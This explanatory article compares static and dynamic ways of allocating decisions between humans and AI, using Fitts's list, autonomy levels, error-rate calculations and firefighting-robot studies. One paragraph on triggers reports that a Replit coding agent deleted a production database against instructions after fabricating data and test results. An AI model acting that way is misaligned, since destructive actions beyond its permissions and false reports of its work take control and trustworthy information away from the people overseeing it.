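# Dynamic and static allocation of decisions between humans and AI

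## What does it mean to allocate a decision, and when is the allocation dynamic?

Allocating a decision means giving a human or an AI system the authority to make it. The question of who decides arises wherever people and AI systems share work, from firefighting to defending computer networks. In a static allocation, designers settle who decides before work begins, usually according to the type of task. In a dynamic allocation, this can change during work, so the human may make a given kind of decision at one moment and the AI at another. Psychologists and engineers have written about static allocation since around 1950, when the pressing case was air traffic control. Dynamic allocation came later, partly out of frustration with static allocation.

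Consider a burning office building with people trapped inside, a robot searching it, and a human partner supervising the robot. The robot finds a critically injured victim, and somebody must decide whether to send firefighters in. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, put this decision into a simulation that follows the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's real work with its firefighting robot. The simulated robot predicts the moral sensitivity of each decision, meaning how far it touches people's welfare, rights or values, on a scale from zero to six. If the prediction exceeds a set threshold, the robot passes the decision to the human. Otherwise it decides for itself. For sending in a rescuer, the prediction is a short sum whose weights the researchers fitted to people's ratings of such situations:

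$$M = 6.47 - 0.050\,R - 1.91\,T - 0.48\,D$$

$R$ is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. $T$ is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. $D$ is 1 if the victim lies close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

Suppose the victim is far from the source. With 60 minutes left and the temperature still below the safety threshold, $M$ is 1.56. At 45 minutes, with the temperature now above the safety threshold, $M$ is 4.22, and at 20 minutes it is 5.47. A robot whose threshold for $M$ is 5.0 would make the decision itself in the first two situations and hand it to the human in the third. The decision is always whether to send someone in, and only the time left and the temperature change. The human can also take a decision from the robot, or give it one, at any point.

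### Doing a task and deciding within it

By contrast, firefighters in Rotterdam mostly steer their real robots by remote control, according to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024). The robot goes where people cannot safely go, carries thermal cameras and explosion sensors, and puts out fires. Firefighters use its measurements to make decisions about switching tactics, rescuing victims or sending people in. So the robot does a large part of the task but has almost no authority over the decisions within it.

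Military writing makes the same distinction between authority and execution more sharply. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), a machine may carry out a moral decision, such as releasing a weapon, entirely by itself, provided that humans made the decision beforehand.

People can also be responsible for a whole system while the machine does nearly all the work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Their authority can become nominal. The military paper gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly transfers full control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver formally holds the decision but has had neither the time nor the awareness of the traffic to make it, and is then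 blamed for a design fault. A handover, the passing of a decision from AI to human or back, therefore has to include enough time for the receiver to understand the situation.

Researchers disagree about how much authority a machine may be given. Both the military paper and the firefighting work aim for meaningful human control, in which people understand and can influence an AI system well enough to be responsible for what it does. In the military paper, this requires humans to make every moral decision. Verhagen and colleagues took much the same position in 2024, assigning moral decisions to humans and non-moral ones to robots. Their 2025 simulation relaxes this by letting the robot make the less sensitive moral decisions, while the human can override it. The disagreement is about whether only a person should make even these less sensitive decisions. Using a threshold on a numerical scale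 treats this as a question of degree and requires someone to choose the threshold.

### Static allocation, from Fitts's list to autonomy levels

The classic method of static allocation comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report for the United States' Air Navigation Development Board. In it, ten psychologists planning research for a future air traffic system thought that any decision to build a piece of equipment depends on first deciding what people should do and what machines should do. They looked for a general answer by comparing people with machines, and produced a list of eleven statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list in full. It is paraphrased below.

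| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
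| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The report backs some of these entries with measurements. When experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. An automatic pilot would have been much quicker. The entry on judgment rests on an argument about experience. An air traffic controller facing an emergency unlike any he has seen can draw on similar cases he has met or heard about, which no machine of the day could do.

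A designer can turn the list into a method by breaking the work into functions, judging whether people or machines do each one better, automating those that machines do better, and leaving the rest to the operator. In the burning building, a designer using this method would assign hosing down the fire to the robot and the choice to risk firefighters' lives to a person, because that choice calls for judgment. The allocation would be the same whether the building had an hour left or ten minutes.

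Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and they called some of their own statements little better than informed opinion. de Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a broad theory of why people automate what they do. They report that many critics find it outdated and static, but they also cite a 1997 review that found the list and its variants to be the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

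The list gives each function to one party or the other, but the division can also be graded. The 1951 report already sketched four arrangements for a whole control system: full automation, automation with a human monitor, partial automation in which people perform the critical functions, and human control with better displays and computing aids. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator's control of remote underwater vehicles varies with the degree of automation. Their report became the usual reference for autonomy levels, which grade how much a system may decide and do without human approval. On the lowest of its ten levels, the human makes every decision. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, acts if the human approves, and acts unless the human vetoes it in time. At the highest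 level, the computer decides and acts on its own, and also decides whether to inform the human.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) contrasts the older practice of assigning a task wholly to a human or a machine with intermediate levels of automation, which researchers proposed to keep the operator involved and aware of the situation. But using an intermediate level does not make the allocation dynamic. If designers choose "acts once the human approves" for a task and the system works that way under all conditions, the allocation is as static as one from Fitts's list.

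### When an allocation counts as dynamic

The move to dynamic allocation began with a question that de Winter and Dodou quote from a 1994 text by Rouse: why give a task strictly to one performer when, in many situations, either the human or the computer could do it acceptably? The better choice may then depend on conditions that vary while the task stays the same, such as the time left, the operator's workload, uncertainty, or the stakes. These conditions are situational demands, whereas task characteristics are what designers can know beforehand, such as a task's usual risk, complexity, and need for speed.

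An allocation is dynamic when the assignment depends on something that can be learned only during the work, even if the rule for making the assignment is fixed. In the firefighting simulation, the researchers chose the formula and the threshold before anyone started work and changed neither afterwards. But they could not know in advance how hot the building would be when the robot found a victim, and the assignment depended on that. Splitting "sending in firefighters" into many narrow kinds of task, one for every combination of heat and time, would not make the allocation static in practice, because someone would still have to check during the fire which kind had come up.

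Every dynamic allocation needs a trigger, the measured condition or request that causes a decision to move between the human and the AI. Dynamic allocations are usually classified by who may start the change.

In an *adaptive* allocation, the system starts the change in who does what. For example, in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) estimates an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural data and uses the estimate to trigger assistance while the operator is working. The operator doesn't have to ask for help, which is an advantage if overload stops people from asking. But a bad estimate can change the division of work when nobody wanted it changed.

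In an *adaptable* allocation, the human initiates any change in who makes a decision. For example, a firefighter might let a robot find its own way through a smoky corridor, then take back the steering when it nears a victim. The human keeps control over the division of work but has one more thing to attend to.

In a *mixed-initiative* allocation, either the human or the AI may start a reallocation. The burning building is an example, because the robot hands a decision over when the predicted sensitivity is too high, and the human may reallocate a decision at will. Each can correct some of the other's omissions. If the robot misjudges a grave decision as minor and keeps it, the human can still intervene, but only after noticing the mistake.

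The terms vary between fields. Begum and Aqlan (2025) contrast "deterministic" with "dynamic" allocation in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, a review that examines 17 studies closely. Their examples of dynamic allocation include a software manager that redistributes tasks according to the operator's workload and performance, and a mathematical model that assigns tasks using estimates of the operator's workload and trust. The developers tested both in simulation.

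### In, on and off the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role while the machine works. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate these terms with firefighting robots. A human *in the loop* gives informed approval to every element of the robot's behaviour, as a firefighter does when steering it remotely. When the human is *off the loop*, the robot explores the building and makes decisions, including moral ones, without an operator. A human *on the loop* supervises the robot and intervenes when necessary, for example by overruling its route.

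They classify dynamic allocation as human-on-the-loop because the human supervises throughout. But the human can be more closely involved in a single decision. Once the robot hands over the decision about whether to send firefighters in, the human makes it rather than watching the robot make it.

Fitts and colleagues trusted humans least in the role of supervisor. They wrote that people who must watch through long periods of inactivity grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and that a person cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the events just before it. They even proposed, as a working principle, that machines should monitor people instead. The chairman of the committee behind the report expected readers to dispute this and wanted experiments to settle it. The worry applies to any allocation that leaves a human on the loop. A dynamic allocation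 at least gives the supervisor some decisions to make, though how many depends on where the designers set the threshold.

### Three settings that can vary separately

Sheridan and Verplank's scale combines several variables. Its middle steps differ in who has the final say, while several of the upper steps differ mainly in what the computer tells the human afterwards. Separating these variables helps in judging evidence, and the firefighting simulation allows this because its designers could change each one while holding the others constant.

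Who makes a particular decision depends on the situation. With a threshold of 5.0, the decision about the victim moves from the robot to the human when $M$ rises from 4.22 to 5.47.

How much the AI may do on its own depends on the threshold. Verhagen and colleagues built two versions of the robot, one that keeps decisions up to a sensitivity of 5.0 and one that keeps them only up to 3.5. In the building with 45 minutes left, where $M$ is 4.22, the first robot decides for itself whether to send firefighters in, while the second asks the human.

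An AI can change what it tells the human without reallocating any decision. In the experiment, every version of the robot described the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group of participants received only this information. A second also saw how much each feature, such as temperature, had contributed to the prediction, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The robot used the same allocation rule for all three groups, but people could override it, so an explanation might still affect who decided.

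## Why can the kind of task not settle who should decide?

An organisation adopting an AI system usually wants to know beforehand which decisions the system will make. Looking at the kinds of work involved is a sensible way to find out. People who do this today are more careful than a literal reader of Fitts's list would be, because they consider how much harm an error would do as well as who performs a function better.

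### The case for allocating by task

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk (the likely consequences of an error) and complexity (how ambiguous and mentally demanding the work is). Three levels of each give nine categories, which they match to three roles for the AI. An autonomous AI works with minimal human involvement and suits simple, low-risk decisions, such as approving routine requests for time off. An assistive AI shares the work with a person, for example in inspecting infrastructure. An adversarial AI, which they recommend for medical diagnosis, challenges a person's reasoning but leaves the decision to that person. People's preferences can override these matches, since a parent, for example, may want to read the bedtime story even if a machine could do it.

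The reasoning behind the scheme is sound but incomplete. If an AI wrongly refuses someone a day off, the mistake is easy to correct, so an organisation loses little by leaving the decision to the AI. In cancer diagnosis, a rare mistake can be disastrous, so Afroogh and colleagues want a person involved even where the AI is more accurate on average.

Settling roles in advance also has practical advantages. Drawing on psychology, computer science and research on organisations, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, that teams perform better when each member has defined responsibilities. Clear roles also let an auditor trace which parts of a decision came from the AI and which from a person.

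Experiments provide evidence that the type of task matters. Afroogh and colleagues rely on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who pooled 106 experiments and compared human-AI combinations with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. They did worse by 0.27 on decision tasks but showed gains on tasks that involved creating something.

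However, the same meta-analysis found that relative ability made a much bigger difference than the type of task. When people outperformed the AI, combining the two improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations. The combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI was better than the people. Unlike risk, relative ability depends on the person as well as the task, since the same AI may be better than a novice and worse than an expert at the same job. The meta-analysis compares separate experiments, so it doesn't show whether relative ability also changes during a day's work.

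Afroogh and colleagues expect roles to change as people gain expertise and trust, and as the risk and complexity of the work shift. They leave building "genuinely adaptive systems" to future research. At its best, the static view therefore offers a well-reasoned starting allocation, but that allocation can be wrong an hour later if the situation has changed.

### How the better decider can change while the task stays the same

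People's performance and their use of AI vary in ways a designer can't predict from a description of the task. Gonzalez and colleagues accept that task characteristics matter, and they expect the largest gains from human-AI teams on complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors. But they add that fatigue makes people err more, which raises the relative value of the AI, and also makes people slower to respond to its alerts. Under time pressure, people may rely on an AI because it is fast, or bypass it because it slows them down.

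AI performance varies as well. Jordan, an early critic of Fitts's list, wrote in 1963 that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility. That contrast fits modern AI systems less well. Gonzalez and colleagues describe systems that do routine checks very well but fail silently, and with high confidence, in unfamiliar conditions.

The two parties may also have different information. Suppose a firefighter and a robot must choose which room to search first. At the start the firefighter can hear someone calling, which the robot's sensors don't pick up, so the firefighter is better placed to choose. Ten minutes later the calling has stopped and smoke has filled the corridor, but the robot's thermal camera still works. Now the robot is better placed to choose, even though the task is the same.

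If either the human or the AI gets worse at a task while the other doesn't, their ranking can reverse. A rule based only on the kind of task assigns the decision to the same one before and after the reversal, so the worse decider gets it in at least one of the two situations. Measuring average performance more precisely wouldn't help, because each one's average is the same in both situations.

A drop in one party's accuracy is a reason to reallocate a decision only if the other party becomes more accurate. If a tired person is less accurate than a rested one but still more accurate than the AI, fatigue gives no reason to reallocate the decision. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses an object recognition task in which human and machine performance overlap depending on the experimental conditions, so either can be more accurate.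 It combines the two judgments, whereas allocation gives the decision to one party.

### How much a fixed allocation loses

A short calculation shows how much loss the reversal causes. For one kind of task, let $s$ be a situation that can arise, such as a quiet hour or a rush, and let $p(s)$ be the share of decisions that fall in that situation. $L_H(s)$ is the average loss when the human decides in it, and $L_A(s)$ is the average loss when the AI does. The loss can be an error rate or a measure that gives grave errors more weight.

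A designer who must choose one party for all situations does best by choosing whichever has the smaller average loss:

$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \min\Big(\sum_s p(s)\,L_H(s),\ \sum_s p(s)\,L_A(s)\Big)$$

An ideal dynamic allocation picks the better party in each situation, and its loss is the average of those smaller losses:

$$L_{\text{dynamic}} = \sum_s p(s)\,\min\big(L_H(s),\,L_A(s)\big)$$

The dynamic loss is never greater than the fixed loss. In every situation, the smaller of the two parties' losses is at most the human's loss and at most the AI's, so the average of the smaller losses is at most either party's average. The fixed loss is the lower of those two averages. The dynamic and fixed losses are equal only if the same party is at least as good as the other in every situation that occurs.

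Here is an invented example. A person and an AI can each make a certain kind of decision, and the person is sometimes overloaded.

| Situation | Share of decisions | Human errs on | AI errs on | Better decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60% | 5% | 12% | Human |
| Overloaded | 40% | 25% | 12% | AI |
| All decisions | 100% | 13% | 12% | AI, narrowly |

If the human always decides, the error rate is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 25 = 13\%$. If the AI always decides, it is 12%, so a designer choosing between fixed allocations would pick the AI. If the human decides in quiet periods and the AI takes over during overload, the error rate is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 12 = 7.8\%$.

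In a thousand decisions, that is 78 errors instead of 120. The difference comes entirely from the 600 decisions made in quiet periods. The designer who picked the AI for its better average gave it those decisions too, and it makes 72 errors on them where the person would have made 30.

Real systems don't know for certain whether someone is overloaded. Suppose the system misreads the situation with probability $q$, equally often in quiet and busy periods. When it mistakes quiet for overload, the AI decides and errs 12% of the time instead of 5%. When it mistakes overload for quiet, the human decides and errs 25% of the time instead of 12%. The error rate in per cent becomes:

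$$7.8 + q\,(0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 13) = 7.8 + 9.4q$$

With one misreading in ten, the error rate is about 8.7%. It reaches 12%, the rate for always using the AI, when $q$ is about 0.45. At $q = 0.5$ the choice is a coin toss and the error rate is 12.5%, midway between the rates for the two fixed allocations. So in this example even a rather poor measure of workload would be worth using, because the two parties' error rates are far apart in both situations. Missing an overload adds 13 points to the error rate and a false alarm adds 7, so a designer should accept some false alarms to avoid misses.

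Handovers may themselves cause errors. If they add $h$ percentage points to the overall error rate, switching no longer reduces errors compared with leaving every decision to the AI once $q$ reaches $(4.2 - h)/9.4$. That threshold is about 0.23 when $h = 2$. When $h = 4.2$, it is zero, so even a system that classifies every situation correctly does no better than the AI alone.

### When switching gains nothing

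Now suppose the AI in the example errs on only 4% of decisions, whether or not the human is overloaded. The human's error rate still rises from 5% to 25% under overload, so the AI is better in both situations. Always using the AI gives a 4% error rate, the same as ideal switching. If the AI instead erred on 30% of decisions in both situations, the human should always decide.

Between these extremes, the saving from switching depends on how close the two averages are. If the AI's error rate is $a$ per cent in both situations, the AI is the better fixed choice while $a$ is between 5 and 13, and ideal switching saves $0.6(a - 5)$ points. Between 13 and 25, the human is the better fixed choice and switching saves $0.4(25 - a)$ points. The saving peaks at 4.8 points when $a$ is 13, where the averages are equal and the designer has no reason to prefer either party. Reducing the AI's error rate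 from 12% to 8% would lower the saving from 4.2 points to 1.8.

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) also says that combining humans and AI matters when neither performs better across all instances. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, many studies in which AI advice improved people's decisions used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised. Those people could have done better by always following the advice, which raises the question of why a human should be involved, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

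But an AI that is better on average isn't necessarily better on every case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, and an algorithm judging every image had an error rate of 4%. Dividing the images between the algorithm and the doctors lowered the rate to roughly 3.5%.

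Raghu and colleagues wrote the problem as a choice of which images should go to the algorithm alone, the set $S$, and how to spend a limited amount $B$ of doctors' effort on the remaining set $T$:

$$\min\ \sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B$$

Here $g(x)$ is the algorithm's loss on image $x$, and $f(x, k_x)$ is the doctors' loss when they put $k_x$ units of effort into it. A unit could be a length of time or one more doctor looking at the image.

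The improvement had two causes. First, the algorithm's error rate varied widely between images. It made no errors on about 40% of them and far more than its average on a small set, which doctors could take instead. Second, doctors who no longer had to look at the easy images could give the others a second or third opinion. The researchers could measure this benefit because several doctors had graded each image. Part of the extra half point therefore came from these additional opinions rather than from matching images to the better judge.

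Their framework also allows an error by the algorithm to count for more than an error by a doctor. However heavy this penalty is, it doesn't favour using doctors for every image, because it adds nothing on images where the algorithm makes no errors.

This is good evidence that averages can hide reversals within a single task. It is weaker evidence about changing conditions, because the images varied but workloads stayed constant during the study.

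### Objections to comparing people with machines

Like Fitts's list, the calculation compares people with machines and gives the decision to whichever does better. Jordan thought this comparison was the mistake. He conceded that the facts in the various versions of the list were correct, but argued that if designers describe what a person does in terms that also apply to a machine, engineers can eventually build a machine that does it better, and every comparison will end with the person's removal. He wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary instead.

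In the example, the calculation does leave the human with nothing to decide once the AI's error rate falls to 5%. Whether this is a fault depends on whether anything besides errors matters. Gonzalez and colleagues think responsibility does, and that people must keep authority over consequential decisions because an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm.

If accountability is the reason for giving a person a decision, that reason doesn't change with their workload, so the kind of task could settle who decides. The argument from changing situations applies only to decisions that people are willing to give to either party. But in the example, insisting on a human means accepting a 13% error rate when 7.8% was possible, and making an overloaded person accountable for the difference.

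Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object instead to the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. ("MABA-MABA" is short for "men are better at, machines are better at".) When designers automate part of a job, the people doing the rest have to change their skills and routines, so a comparison made beforehand describes a way of working that no longer exists. Fitts and colleagues had already warned in 1951 that a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose some skill at landing by hand.

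This means that $L_H(s)$ in the calculation may depend on the allocation itself. Suppose the person in the example gets out of practice because the AI makes 40% of the decisions, and their error rate in quiet periods rises from 5% to 10%. Switching then gives an overall error rate of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 12 = 10.8\%$, so it loses most of its advantage over always using the AI. Sharing decisions can also improve human performance, as with the eye images, where doctors did better on the remaining cases because the algorithm had freed some of their effort.

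Dekker and Woods's objection therefore applies to dynamic allocation too, because it still requires deciding who does what, only more often. They would rather ask how to make people and automation get along. De Winter and Dodou, defending the list, reply that such theories don't tell a designer whether to automate a given function. That seems right, and a designer does need an answer. But the objection is a good reason to measure people's errors while they work under the proposed allocation, instead of reusing figures from before it was introduced.

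Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, build this dependence on the past into their definition of complementarity. At step $t$ of an interaction, a human and an AI complement each other if they achieve more together than either would alone, given everything that has happened so far:

$$r(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}) > \max\big(r(x_t, a_t^{H}, \varnothing; \tau_{<t}),\ r(x_t, \varnothing, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})\big)$$

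Here $r$ is the value of the outcome, $x_t$ is the current context, the two $a_t$ terms are what the human and the AI do, $\varnothing$ means one of them does nothing, and $\tau_{<t}$ is the history of the interaction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a software developer who relies on an AI coding assistant, becomes cautious after some incorrect output, and relies on it again once it has proved reliable. The developer does the same kind of work throughout but supervises the assistant differently depending on what has happened.

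Chen and colleagues also point out that an action people prefer in the moment can make later steps worse, for example by encouraging them to rely on the AI too much. If so, choosing the party with the smaller loss at each moment won't necessarily give the smallest loss over a whole day. The "ideal" figure of 7.8% is ideal only if today's allocation doesn't affect tomorrow's error rates. They are setting out a research agenda and don't measure the size of this effect.

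### Can a finer description of the task absorb the situation?

A defender of static allocation can reply that the example describes the task too broadly. "Deciding a case when the workload is light" and "deciding a case when the human is overloaded" could count as two kinds of task, the first for the human and the second for the AI. Designers could then write down the whole allocation before work begins.

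Some useful allocations have this form. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Dai and Singh on how a clinic should use AI for patients with different levels of risk. For low-risk patients, the AI works best as a gatekeeper that screens them first. For high-risk patients, it works best as a second opinion after a specialist has seen them. For patients in between, where uncertainty is greatest, it was sometimes best not to use the AI. Diagnosis would be a single entry on a coarse list, but here it needs three, one for each level of risk.

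Whether a clinic could fix this allocation in advance depends on when it learns each patient's risk. If it can work out the risk from medical records the night before, it can assign every case before opening. An emergency department could have the same list of narrow tasks, but it can't assign cases in advance because it doesn't know who will come in, and a patient's condition may change in the waiting room.

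The role of information can be put into the calculation. Let $I$ be whatever the designer or the system knows when choosing who decides. The lowest loss they can achieve is

$$L(I) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\mathbb{E}[L_H \mid I],\ \mathbb{E}[L_A \mid I]\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[L_H \mid I]$ is the loss to expect from the human given that information. If $I$ contains only the kind of task, this is the fixed loss, 12% in the example. If $I$ contains the full situation, it is the ideal dynamic loss, 7.8%. Partial information gives something in between.

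Suppose half the decisions fall in the daytime, when the person is overloaded 70% of the time, and half at night, when the person is overloaded 10% of the time. The overall overload rate is still 40%. In the daytime the person would err on 19% of decisions and the AI on 12%, so the AI should decide. At night the person would err on only 7%, so the person should decide. A timetable drawn up weeks ahead would therefore bring the error rate down to 9.5%, without sensors or switching in response to events.

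The timetable saves 2.5 of the 4.2 percentage points that ideal switching would save, so it is much harder to beat than always using the AI. A system that tracks workload as it changes has an error rate of $7.8 + 9.4q$, which exceeds the timetable's 9.5% once $q$ passes about 0.18. A designer who compares a dynamic system only with the crudest fixed allocation, always using the AI, will therefore overrate the dynamic system.

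The redescription reply is therefore partly right. A timetable would achieve the full 7.8% if overload followed the clock exactly, but would be no better than always using the AI if overload had nothing to do with the clock. The two sides disagree about how much of the relevant information exists at design time and how much appears only during work, so they don't need to argue about what counts as a task. The proportions will differ from one workplace to another.

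Hancock and Scallen wrote in 1996, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, that designers never know enough about the situation to describe every task in the terms that Fitts's list requires. This is plausible for the burning building, but less so for work with regular hours and predictable peaks.

Designers also can't fully know beforehand what state the person deciding will be in. In a 2025 article on complementarity in dynamic decision making, Gonzalez and Heidari propose "cognitive AI", models that emulate human reasoning and memory. Carnegie Mellon University describes the idea as giving the AI a changing representation of the person's mental state, which it uses to adjust its support. A reply, *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, disputes whether the AI has to emulate human cognition, arguing that ordinary models trained on records of human behaviour already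 pick up human-like patterns. Either kind of model would still need to observe the person at work to tell whether they were overloaded at a given moment.

Some of the relevant information isn't available even during work. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that complementarity can't be measured directly while decisions are under way, only evaluated afterwards. The same is true of the two losses, since nothing shows which party would get a case wrong when it comes up. A system has to rely on signals such as workload, time left or the AI's confidence, and in the example $q$ is the probability that those signals mislead it.

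## How can a system choose who decides from moment to moment?

A system that reallocates decisions during work has to choose repeatedly who decides, based on imperfect signals. It senses the situation, estimates how well the human and the AI would each decide, and compares the two. If the comparison favours a change, the system reallocates the decision, tells the human, and lets the human override it.

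The person in the earlier example errs on 5% of decisions in quiet periods and 25% when overloaded, and works beside an AI whose error rate is always 12%. From a queue of nine waiting cases, the system estimates a 70% chance that the person is overloaded. The person's expected error rate is then $0.7 \times 25 + 0.3 \times 5 = 19\%$, so the system gives the next case to the AI and displays a message with a button that lets the person take the case back. More generally, if $p$ is the probability of overload, the person's expected error rate is $5 + 20p$ per cent, which exceeds the AI's 12% when $p$ is above 0.35.

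*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, describes systems that combine adaptive and adaptable allocation by letting a person override the machine's choice of autonomy level. This protects against a bad estimate by the machine. But the survey also notes that high workload and fatigue may make people complacent, so that they miss failures of the automation. If the system gives the AI more authority because the person is overloaded, that person may then be less likely to notice when an override is needed.

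### What can trigger a change

*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) traces adaptive automation to work in the 1990s, in which a system could shift control between human and machine based on the state of the environment, the state of the person, or performance on the task. Current systems also use the AI's confidence and the predicted stakes.

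External events, such as a fire getting hotter, a queue growing or the AI making a visible mistake, are often the easiest trigger to observe. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already fabricated data and test results. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that early incidents should prompt a supervisor to reconsider how much to delegate. However, an event trigger works only if somebody or something notices the event in time.

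Measured workload is closer to what matters in the example, because overload is what makes the person perform worse. Asking people how busy they are is simpler than measuring it, but according to the surveillance paper, they tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. Measurement can also miss some kinds of overload. *SAHRTA* (2020), a design for adaptive human-robot teams, notes that most such systems track cognitive workload, although physical, visual, auditory and speech demands can also overload someone. It also treats underload as a problem, since a system that takes over too much may leave the person with too little to do.

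A system needs a model of human performance to predict how many errors a person will make, because a workload reading alone doesn't show this. In *HAAS* (2026), Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues simulate a worker whose fatigue, on a scale from zero to one, rises by 0.07 per hour of work and falls by 0.12 per hour of rest, with adjustments for complex tasks and for switching. They chose plausible values rather than measuring them on workers. Such a model can predict mistakes before they happen, but only if its fatigue curve resembles the actual worker's.

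Allocating decisions by their predicted stakes determines who should be accountable for them, without estimating who would decide better. The firefighting robot's moral-sensitivity threshold works this way, so the robot can give a grave decision to an exhausted person unless it also checks that person's workload.

### Letting the more confident party decide

An AI's confidence is available for every case and takes almost no effort to record. In the usual arrangement, the AI decides when its confidence is high, and a person decides when it is low. But the person may be even less sure, so another approach compares the AI's confidence with the person's.

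Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, tested this with 100 people recruited online. In each of 100 trials, a participant drove two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which responded with less delay. A simulated AI then gave its answer. Both rated their confidence from one to four, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 70% and took its confidence ratings from other people who had done the same task. They excluded participants who were too inaccurate or gave nearly the same rating throughout, which left 80.

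When the person and the AI disagreed, taking the more confident answer was right more often than letting the person make the final choice. With a well-calibrated AI, the more confident answer was right 64.28% of the time, and the person's final choice was right 60.24% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, the accuracy of taking the more confident answer with a well-calibrated AI is 74.95%, with no explanation for the difference, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

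The results depended heavily on the AI's calibration, which Nguyen and colleagues measured as the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one. The well-calibrated AI used ratings from people who scored at least 65% on this measure, and the poorly calibrated AI used ratings from people who scored at most 55%, where 50% is chance. The poorly calibrated AI was often confident when wrong, so the rule overrode people who were right. It also misled people who kept the final choice. About 26% of the answers they changed went from right to wrong, compared with 11% for people working with the well-calibrated AI.

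Their measure is largely unaffected by whether someone tends to give high or low ratings, so it fairly tests whether confidence tracks accuracy but doesn't fully test whether the rule will work. Suppose an AI rates its correct answers four and its wrong answers three, while a cautious person uses two and one. Both sets of ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the AI wins every disagreement, even when the person is right. A designer has to put the ratings on a common scale before comparing them, for example by replacing each rating with how often that rater's past answers with the same rating were correct.

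### Threshold rules

The simplest rule reallocates a decision whenever a signal crosses a set value. In the example, the AI decides when the estimated probability of overload is above 35%, and the person decides when it is below. This rule is correct for any single decision, but when the estimate hovers around 35%, each small fluctuation causes a handover. *SAHRTA* describes a possible "yo-yo effect", in which frequent switching itself raises workload. If workload is also the trigger, this could cause more switching.

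Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. The decision passes to the AI only when the estimate rises above the high threshold, and returns to the person only when it falls below the low one. While the estimate is between the two, whoever is deciding continues to decide. The table shows ten invented readings, taken one minute apart, with the person deciding at the start.

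| Minute | Estimated chance of overload | One threshold (35%) | Two thresholds (50% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | Human | Human |
| 2 | 37% | AI | Human |
| 3 | 34% | Human | Human |
| 4 | 38% | AI | Human |
| 5 | 52% | AI | AI |
| 6 | 41% | AI | AI |
| 7 | 33% | Human | AI |
| 8 | 37% | AI | AI |
| 9 | 28% | Human | AI |
| 10 | 15% | Human | Human |

The single threshold causes six handovers and the pair causes two. With the pair, the slightly worse party decides in minutes 2, 4, 7 and 9, but the person and the AI are almost equally good when the estimate is near 35%. In minute 2, for example, the person's expected error rate is 12.4% and the AI's is 12%. With one decision a minute, these four minutes add only 0.028 expected errors in total. The pair avoids four handovers, so it is worth using here if each handover does more harm than 0.007 of an error.

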